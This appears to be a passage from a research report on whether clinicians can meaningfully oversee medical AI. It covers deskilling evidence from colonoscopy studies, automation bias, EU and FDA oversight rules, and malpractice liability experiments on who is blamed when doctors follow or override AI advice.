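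Judges have as much authority as anyone to reject a recommendation. Since 2011, Kentucky has required them to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the law produced only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. People with secure authority can thus make an algorithm nearly irrelevant, so authority alone isn't enough to combine human judgment and algorithms well. The finding doesn't show whether the judges or the scores were right more often.

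In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), policy researcher Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people generally cannot do the checking these policies require. The policies may still make a flawed tool seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person who makes the final decision. When the tool causes harm, blame then falls on that person instead of on the agency that bought it or the company that built it. Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review, before adopting an algorithm.

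Some front-line workers do catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused software to display some wrong risk scores. The workers who screened calls were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had evidence that didn't come from the score, because they could draw on the call and on other records.

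This reply answers the claim that people can't check algorithms, but it doesn't weaken Green's demand for evidence. The hotline study is the kind of evidence Green wants an agency to produce, and the 15.8% detection rate among junior clinicians is a reason to demand it. Penda's managers were more willing to expand AI Consult partly because clinicians made all the final decisions, which is the reassurance Green distrusts. But Penda had also audited 100 outputs of an earlier version and found none unsafe, and it later measured errors and how officers responded to the alerts.

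A different criticism, from Ji (2026) in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, is that research on human oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person the decision affects. A patient who understands why a health worker changed a prescription can object or mention something the notes left out. This matters most in a clinic with no specialist, where the patient may be the only other person who could notice a mistake.

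### Replacing what a specialist would bring

AI can make up for some of a clinic's missing knowledge by suggesting checks that the staff know how to do. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate and advised Njeri to check his heart. Njeri heard a murmur through a stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. A few seconds of listening could show Njeri whether the AI's concern was justified, while the laypeople who judged photographs of moles had no similar way to check the AI's advice.

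Reference material can replace some knowledge too. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* tested 250 physicians on difficult treatment plans. They averaged 53 points out of 100 unaided, 61 when they could search a medical knowledge base, and 66 with an AI system that used the same knowledge base. Search alone provided about 60% of the improvement seen with the AI system. But the AI's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians it assisted, so better access to information did not make them expert enough to improve on its plans.

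Time is harder to replace. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. In Korom's study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes for officers with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes for those without it. At those rates, an officer working eight hours without a break would see about 29 patients instead of 37. In the later trial, the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, but officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. A clinic that wants its staff to act on warnings probably has to allow for longer visits.

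A clinic can protect its staff's standing by judging why they reject the AI's advice instead of counting how often they do. A senior clinician could review a sample of unresolved alerts and tell officers when they were right to ignore one. The review would also show the clinic where the AI doesn't fit local practice. Because the senior clinician reviews only a sample, a network like Penda can afford this, but an isolated village clinic can't.

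Whether staff decide before or after seeing the AI's answer matters for inexperienced staff too, though the evidence is mixed. In the dermatology experiments, showing the AI's answer first tended to make both laypeople and physicians defer to it more, but made no detectable difference to their final accuracy. If workers write down their own decision first, the AI can check it, as at Penda, and they still have a plan if the system fails.

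None of these measures lets a novice recognise a plausible falsehood about an unfamiliar disease, or notice that a system has become less accurate. A hospital with specialists should therefore not treat a junior's approval of an AI draft as equal to a specialist's. Where there are no specialists, the AI may still be the best advice available. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) found that LLMs' answers to community health workers' questions were rated higher than clinicians' answers, even in Kinyarwanda, and that each cost less than one five-hundredth as much. A health worker who cannot check such an answer may still do better by following it than by guessing, provided someone else regularly tests whether the answers are right.

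## Can doctors keep the skill to overrule the AI?

To overrule an AI system, a doctor has to recognise that its answer is wrong, which usually takes the ability to judge the case without help. Doctors maintain that ability by using it. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. *Ontological deskilling*, an article on expertise in precision medicine, summarises the common worry that doctors who delegate a task to a machine have fewer chances to repeat it, to have their mistakes corrected and to consolidate what they have learned.

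A small loss of skill can make a doctor's review harmful. Suppose an AI is 95% accurate, and a doctor corrects 40% of its errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct answers. Review then raises accuracy to 95.1%. If the doctor's skill fades until they correct only 30% of the errors, and nothing else changes, accuracy after review falls to 94.6%, which is worse than the AI alone.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

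The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to be better protected against bowel cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected polyps on the screen during the procedure. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

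The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the later period. Detection fell at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

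But the study wasn't randomised, and the doctors' workload changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers counted 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The actual increase was larger, because they left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Shorter inspection times would have been a sign of this, but the researchers had no data on how long inspections took.

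Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could only partly adjust for the change in patients.

The detection rate with the AI switched on, 25.3%, is another reason for doubt. It was lower than the rate doctors had achieved before they had any AI, although a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. Hurried work or healthier patients would explain why detection was low both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI looked good in earlier trials partly because doctors in the comparison groups had come to depend on it. The data can't show which explanation is right, because the differences between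 25.3% and both the rate before AI and the later rate without it could be due to chance.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI, but that experience also makes a loss of skill less likely. A change in attention is more plausible. The researchers cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. If doctors get used to waiting for the AI's marks, the habit could carry over to days without it, but it might also disappear quickly.

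Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. Margondai and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The result is reassuring, but the comparison includes only about 90 advanced adenomas and could have missed a fall of nearly half in the detection rate.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

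In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no deskilling after they took the AI away. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the trial, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The Norwegian figures in the table count colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, while the Polish figures count adenomas of any size.

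| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors finished at about the same level as they started. The confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

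Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Stopping may also have made little difference to the experienced Norwegians, because the AI hadn't improved their detection. And if doctors became worse only at finding polyps smaller than 5 mm, the Norwegian figures wouldn't show it.

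A Japanese study makes it less likely that doctors who keep using AI generally get worse at detection without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Like the Polish doctors, the endoscopists worked both with and without AI. Without it, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others stayed about the same. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a modest loss from using AI.

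Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors found far more invasive cancers without AI. They suspect that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team puts the numbers at 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The team answers that doctors would be unlikely to need AI to find cancers averaging about two centimetres, so the two groups of patients probably differed. That is a reasonable reply, but Henry and East also raise a problem for all of these studies. Doctors can improve their detection rate by finding tiny adenomas without necessarily preventing more cancer.

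### Measured loss and opinion

Reviews disagree about deskilling partly because they count different things as evidence of it. In a 2026 review, Heudel, Crochet and Filori call the evidence scarce but consistent across specialties. However, their examples from radiology and pathology are experiments in which wrong AI advice misled doctors. Those experiments show automation bias, which can affect a doctor whose unaided skill is intact. They also describe the Polish study as a randomised trial.

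Sánchez is more careful and treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation. But the review found direct evidence on deskilling only in that study, and it leaves out the contrary results from Norway and Japan.

Much of the remaining literature is opinion. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) cites an industry survey in which nearly 75% of clinicians worried about deskilling, but says there is little empirical evidence that deskilling will become widespread. In ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) found no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, and bases its concern on other kinds of imaging and on research into automation.

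### Doctors who learn with AI

A trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill to overrule it. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call this "upskilling inhibition". It is harder to detect than deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that when an experienced doctor gets worse, earlier assessments reveal the decline, and the obvious remedy is to bring back the missing practice. Trainees have no earlier level of skill to measure against, so a hospital would need to compare them with people who trained without AI.

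Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six new endoscopists, three of whom had trained with AI, on the first 1,000 colonoscopies each performed without it after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also took slightly longer, perhaps because the AI's frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully. The result is less certain than the total of 6,000 patients suggests, because each group had only three doctors and one unusually good one could account for most of the difference.

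The less experienced Norwegian doctors didn't get detectably worse either. But about 17 months passed on average between their first and last phases, so ordinary learning may have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

In both studies, the trainees still examined the whole bowel themselves while the AI pointed things out. People may learn less when an AI gives them the answer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better on math practice problems, but then did worse without it than students who had never had it. An AI tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this harm.

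Training programmes can also overrate people's skill by testing them with the AI on. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had used AI for logic puzzles did worse without it than expected from their assisted scores. They solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked for help. People chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may have asked more often.

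AI can train doctors well when that is its purpose. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026) describes a small randomised study of 12 radiology residents learning to assess breast ultrasounds. Those who learned with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. But *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials of simulation training, found a clear advantage for AI-assisted training only in surgical and other invasive procedures. It found no significant difference in assessment and diagnosis, the skills a doctor needs to overrule an AI.

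Trainees face a different problem if the AI removes cases before they see them. The interim figures from the Swedish breast-screening trial imply that if the AI had cleared the women with low risk scores by itself, 2.6% of the mammograms left for radiologists would have had cancer, compared with 0.6% of all mammograms. A trainee would have seen nearly all of the cancers but few of the plainly normal breasts from which beginners learn how much healthy tissue varies. Trainees would be poorly prepared to read the full range of cases if the AI failed.

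When UK laboratories began testing cervical screening samples for human papillomavirus first, the number that needed examination under a microscope fell by 80 to 85%, according to Heudel and colleagues. The work moved from 45 laboratories to eight, which greatly affected the capacity for training. This change did not involve AI, but an AI that cleared most normal scans could similarly reduce the practice radiologists get.

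### Ways to keep the skill

The most direct remedy is to switch the AI off for some of the work. In a 2025 letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov call for trainees to have regular sessions without AI.

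The Polish centres were already doing something similar, since doctors worked without AI in 47% of the colonoscopies counted after its introduction. If those doctors lost skill, this much unaided work didn't prevent it. The Japanese doctors also split their work between rooms with and without AI, and they showed no decline.

Unaided practice can also deprive patients of better care. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about nine and 14 percentage points. At those rates, a doctor who did 100 of 1,000 colonoscopies a year without AI would find no adenoma in about nine to 14 patients who would have had one found with AI. Most of these adenomas would be small. Patients of the experienced Norwegian doctors might lose almost nothing, because the AI didn't help those doctors. Patients therefore lose most from unaided practice where the AI is most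 useful, which is probably also where doctors depend on it most.

If radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's, they get practice on every case and the patient still benefits from the AI. But this takes more time, as it did for physicians who answered first in Everett's trial. In colonoscopy, the doctor might have to inspect the bowel twice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying cognitive forcing as a way to prevent deskilling, but the experiments described earlier tested only whether it protects doctors from bad advice.

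Hospitals also need a way to notice when a doctor's skill is fading. A doctor's routine colonoscopies are usually too few to show this reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the change and as many from after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. A test with known answers needs far fewer cases, because the hospital can include many with disease and give every doctor the same ones. At 50 mammograms an hour, a test of 100 would take two hours. Sánchez proposes evaluating audits of doctors' unaided skill as a safety measure, but says they still need validation.

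People tend to look harder when they know they are being tested. If inattention caused the Polish decline, the doctors might pass a test and still miss adenomas in routine work. Planting known AI errors among ordinary cases would also test their attention, but this is hard during a live colonoscopy. Simulators let doctors practise for rare failures without risk to patients, but the trials in the meta-analysis tested training in new skills rather than maintaining old ones.

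### Skills that can lapse

Doctors don't need to keep every skill that a machine takes over. In an interview quoted on the health forum HIFA, the researcher Charlotte Blease calls some deskilling inevitable and "not necessarily a bad thing" if AI becomes consistently better at certain technical tasks. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that endoscopists who rely on AI to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They think this shift becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the AI is unavailable or misleading.

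Most doctors have safely given up counting blood cells by hand. Laboratory machines do it better, and staff check the machines using control samples with known values. These checks can reveal faults that the doctor who ordered the test could not have noticed. The laboratory also has specialists who can examine unusual samples under a microscope.

Finding polyps is a riskier skill to give up. There is no control sample during a colonoscopy, and the doctor may be the only person present who can recognise a polyp that the AI hasn't marked. Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that doctors who wait for the AI's marks may miss lesions it doesn't detect. A hospital might still accept this if the AI found enough extra disease to outweigh those misses. But it could no longer rely on the doctor making the final decision to catch what the AI misses. It would have to test the AI in some other way or have a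 smaller group of specialists regularly practise without it.

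## Who is responsible when the final decision is wrong?

A doctor may lack the skill, time or information to catch an AI system's error and still be held responsible for it. Safety regulation determines what developers and hospitals must do before a system reaches patients, and liability law determines who pays when a patient is harmed. Both rely heavily on the doctor who makes the final decision.

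### Oversight duties in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help these people stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities. According to the guide, most clinical AI tools will probably count as high-risk, and the maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

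Neither duty applies to medical devices yet. The guide gives August 2026 as the deadline, but the EU amended the Act in July. The new date for AI in products that EU safety law already covers is 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the whole part of the Act on high-risk systems, including both articles. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing AI systems.

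In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, according to Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to keep them fully within the Act. The Commission can still relax particular requirements where device law already protects patients equally well.

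Even from 2028, a hospital could satisfy the wording of Article 26 and leave its doctors unable to check the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues listed time among the four things a reviewer needs. Article 26 doesn't mention time, though it could count as "necessary support". A hospital could train its radiologists thoroughly and still schedule seven seconds for each scan. Qazi's first trial of AI-trained physicians showed that awareness of automation bias isn't enough either.

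### When the FDA relies on the doctor

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a recommendation can exempt software from regulation as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that gives advice to health professionals isn't a device if it meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings
- it works from medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines
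- it supports a professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease
- it enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that, to meet the last condition, developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software and have the output flag missing or unusual patient data. The full text, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), adds that software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because a professional probably won't have time to review the basis for the advice. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history and a few test results. If the same tool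 predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, the rules apply.

This distinction is sensible, but it concerns the urgency of the decision rather than the doctor's workload. A doctor with 200 routine recommendations to approve in a morning may have less time for each than one handling a single emergency. The FDA also left "time-critical" undefined, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out.

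The fourth condition concerns whether the software enables doctors to review its recommendations, but doctors may not review them. Even physicians who could see an LLM's sources often abandoned correct answers when the LLM was wrong. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations, but doesn't require this of all developers. The exemption therefore makes the doctor the main safeguard for software that the regulator hasn't examined. Toro-Tobon and colleagues observe that risk scores in emergency departments are often unregulated, as is much of the generative AI in primary care.

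In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on assessing generative AI somewhat as medicine assesses physicians. Under the approach in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a system would first take standardised tests, for example of its clinical knowledge and its ability to recognise emergencies. Developers would then confirm its performance under more realistic conditions, using anything from old patient records to studies with new patients. The more independently a system acts, and the more harm a wrong answer could do, the more evidence it would need.

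Under the approach described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a developer couldn't make an instruction count as less directive by adding "talk to your doctor". Tests of communication would also cover automation bias, so developers would have to consider how their product affects the person reading its output.

The FDA's discussion paper is not a rule or even draft guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal guidance could be years away. The comparison with physicians is also incomplete, because a physician who passes every exam can still lose their licence or be sued, while a competency test for AI doesn't determine who is responsible for its mistakes. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, describes liability for AI errors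 as largely unaddressed.

### State laws on insurance denials

In some US states, only a clinician may deny insurance coverage for care on grounds of medical necessity. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from making these denials and requires a licensed physician or another competent health professional to decide. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

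The difference in wording matters because Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches. A law that only requires a doctor to decide leaves open whether such a signature counts as a decision. Arizona's law requires individual review, which makes signing in batches much harder to defend, although the law sets no minimum time for each review.

### One brain scan, four outcomes

A patient who sues for malpractice in the US or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The central question is whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision, so a doctor isn't liable merely for being wrong.

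Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with signs of a stroke. A drug that dissolves clots can limit the damage if a clot is the cause, but it can be disastrous if the brain is bleeding. An AI flags bleeding on the scan, but the radiologist doubts the finding.

| | AI right (bleeding) | AI wrong (no bleeding) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the flag | The patient avoids a dangerous drug | The patient misses a useful drug and may sue over blind trust in the AI |
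| Doctor overrides the flag | The patient receives a dangerous drug and may sue over the ignored warning | The patient receives a useful drug |

Courts normally see only the cases where a doctor harmed a patient by following wrong advice from the AI or overriding correct advice. When a doctor is right to override the AI, no one sues, and there may be no record that the doctor prevented a mistake. If the override was wrong, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the AI's correct warning.

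*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* explains that doctors could also face claims for not using an AI tool once it becomes part of standard care. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, suggest that it becomes reasonable to expect doctors to use a tool when it is validated, accessible and integrated into clinical work. Under that standard, a rural doctor whose hospital never bought the software would have a good defence.

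### What mock jurors blame

People tend to judge a doctor more harshly for missing something that an AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. Some read that an AI had been involved and others that it hadn't. The radiologist could look worse for missing an abnormality that the AI had detected than for missing it without any AI.

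Telling participants the AI's error rates weakened this effect, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. This makes sense if the AI raises many false alarms. Most of the tool's flags in the invented thyroid example were wrong, so dismissing one would often be reasonable, but a juror who knows only about the one correct flag can't see that.

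Two experiments on cancer treatment distinguish following an AI's advice from following standard practice. The first, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), analysed answers from 1,356 US adults. Each read about a doctor who gave a woman with ovarian cancer either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. An AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

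In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in the US and Germany. They included German physicians as well as members of the public because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinions often decide a case. The table gives the average ratings from both studies, where higher numbers mean a more reasonable decision.

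| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

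In 2020, Americans rated the same treatment 1.22 points more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. With the AI's agreement held constant, they rated the standard dose 0.68 points more reasonable than the unusual one. By 2023 these differences had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two studies recruited and screened participants differently, which could explain some of the change.

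Tacconelli and colleagues found that participants in all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept an AI's recommendation for standard care than to reject it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting its advice as about equally reasonable. The researchers treated differences of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points among US adults, as equivalent, so a small preference either way remains possible. Rejecting the AI's unusual advice therefore gave the doctor no clear protection, even though it meant giving standard care.

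These ratings are limited evidence of how real juries would decide, because participants heard no competing experts and didn't discuss the case with other jurors. Many real claims also settle before trial. The patient in the study was always harmed, so the AI's advice was wrong whenever the doctor accepted it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Participants may therefore have punished doctors for ignoring a correct warning rather than for disagreeing with a machine.

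### Reading the scan twice

How a radiologist works with the AI also affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people read about a case like the brain scan above. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist missed the bleeding, and the patient received the dangerous drug. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, they interpreted it both before and after seeing the result.

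Nearly 75% of participants thought that the radiologist who looked once had breached their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. But the second radiologist committed to an answer before seeing the flag and also spent more effort on the scan, so the experiment can't show which of these affected participants' judgments. Participants might have judged a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the flag just as favorably.

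The result gives hospitals a legal reason to adopt cognitive forcing, but the procedure may reduce blame without reducing errors. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who answered before seeing the AI's output were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong.

### The pull towards agreement

If juries punish a wrong override more often than wrong agreement, a doctor worried about lawsuits has a reason to follow the AI in close cases. Let q be the doctor's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. Let L₁ be the chance that a court holds the doctor liable after a harmful override, and L₂ the chance after harmful agreement. If both mistakes do equal harm, overriding carries the lower legal risk only when:

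q < L₂ / (L₁ + L₂)

If L₁ and L₂ are equal, the doctor overrides the AI whenever they think it is more likely wrong than right. If L₁ is 75% and L₂ is 50%, the threshold falls from 50% to 40%, so a doctor who gives the AI a 45% chance of being right will follow it despite thinking it is probably wrong. If reading the scan twice reduces L₁ to 53%, the threshold rises to about 49%, and almost all of the pressure to follow the AI disappears. The 50% for L₂ is invented, and the 75% and 53% are taken from mock jurors rather than a court.

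This pressure doesn't always hurt patients. The pathologists in the lung study lost far more correct diagnoses by rejecting the AI's right answers than by accepting its wrong ones, so a nudge towards agreement might have improved their results. The pressure does the most damage when the AI begins to fail, because patients then depend on doctors to contradict it.

Doctors already worry about being sued whether they accept or reject an AI's recommendation. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) were concerned about relying on an AI without thinking critically, which could count as negligence. One also worried about how a record of accepting or rejecting a recommendation might affect their liability. Another said of prescribing, "it's still 100% on me".

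Liability can discourage doctors from using AI, but paying them more to use it can have the opposite effect. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which an AI may be less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients. The risk of liability then discourages doctors from using it for those patients. Making the AI equally accurate for everyone removes that deterrent, but if doctors earn more by using the AI, they may start to use it too much. One result of the model is that doctors who choose to use the AI always follow it, so the findings apply to whether doctors consult the AI, not to how carefully they check it.

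### Who should carry the blame?

The bodies that license US doctors place responsibility on the physician. Ashoo quotes the April 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which holds physicians "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. Taken literally, this goes further than malpractice law, which doesn't hold a careful doctor liable for every bad outcome. The federation also accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation.

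The AMA wants doctors to stay in charge without carrying all the liability. In its August 2026 framework, which Owens describes, the AMA argues that individual tasks will change but that clinical judgment and the responsible use of technology will remain the physician's job. Under a policy it adopted in 2019, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know about a system's risks and prevent harm, and developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for their failures. This position serves doctors' interests by protecting their authority and finances, but it is coherent, since a doctor can be responsible for a treatment decision without being responsible for a hidden software fault.

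Nicholson Price, a law professor, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that giving physicians final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice". Price cites research showing that doctors are badly prepared to ensure an AI works safely for each patient, and asks policymakers for performance standards that allow for differences among users and their situations. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that oversight by clinicians shifts responsibility away from developers and makes clinicians the final guarantors of a system's safety when they are already working at the limits of their time and attention.

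The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at the manual flying they suddenly had to do.

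*From Assistance to Autonomy*, a protocol for a study of AI in facial surgery, cites surveys on who is responsible when AI-assisted care causes harm. The public mostly held physicians responsible, while physicians more often blamed developers and institutions.

Price and Toro-Tobon's team have the stronger argument when errors are hard to detect. The pathologists in the lung study left most of the AI's errors uncorrected, so holding doctors accountable for all such errors would mostly punish them for missing errors that few could catch. But this doesn't excuse a doctor who had the time and information to notice a mistake and didn't look. A fair rule would hold doctors responsible for errors a competent colleague could have noticed under the same conditions, and hold the hospital responsible for those conditions.

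### Remedies and the incentive to check

Sharing liability with developers can weaken a doctor's reason to check the AI, depending on how the law treats careful doctors. As an invented example, suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and each uncaught error leads to $100,000 in compensation. A careful check costs the doctor $100 in time and catches 40% of the errors, so it prevents an average of $400 in losses per case. A doctor who had to pay for every uncaught error would save money by checking. If the developer paid 80% of the compensation, the check would save the doctor only $80, which is less than the $100 it costs.

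A negligence rule avoids this problem if courts can recognise a careful check. A doctor who checks properly then owes nothing, even if they miss the error. A doctor who skips the check faces an average loss of $1,000 per case, or $200 if the developer pays 80%, and both are more than the $100 cost of checking. But a court usually has to judge the check from the record, so doctors may put their effort into notes that look careful, such as two timestamped readings, which are easy to produce without much thought.

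Making developers liable gives them a reason to prevent errors that no doctor could catch. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove.

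Developers might respond to liability by warning doctors to verify every output. Many US courts already hold that the maker of a drug or device fulfils its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor. If a warning also protected the maker of an AI, doctors would again be liable for errors they couldn't realistically find. Developer liability works better if it covers predictable human behaviour, such as a tired doctor accepting a confidently worded but wrong report.

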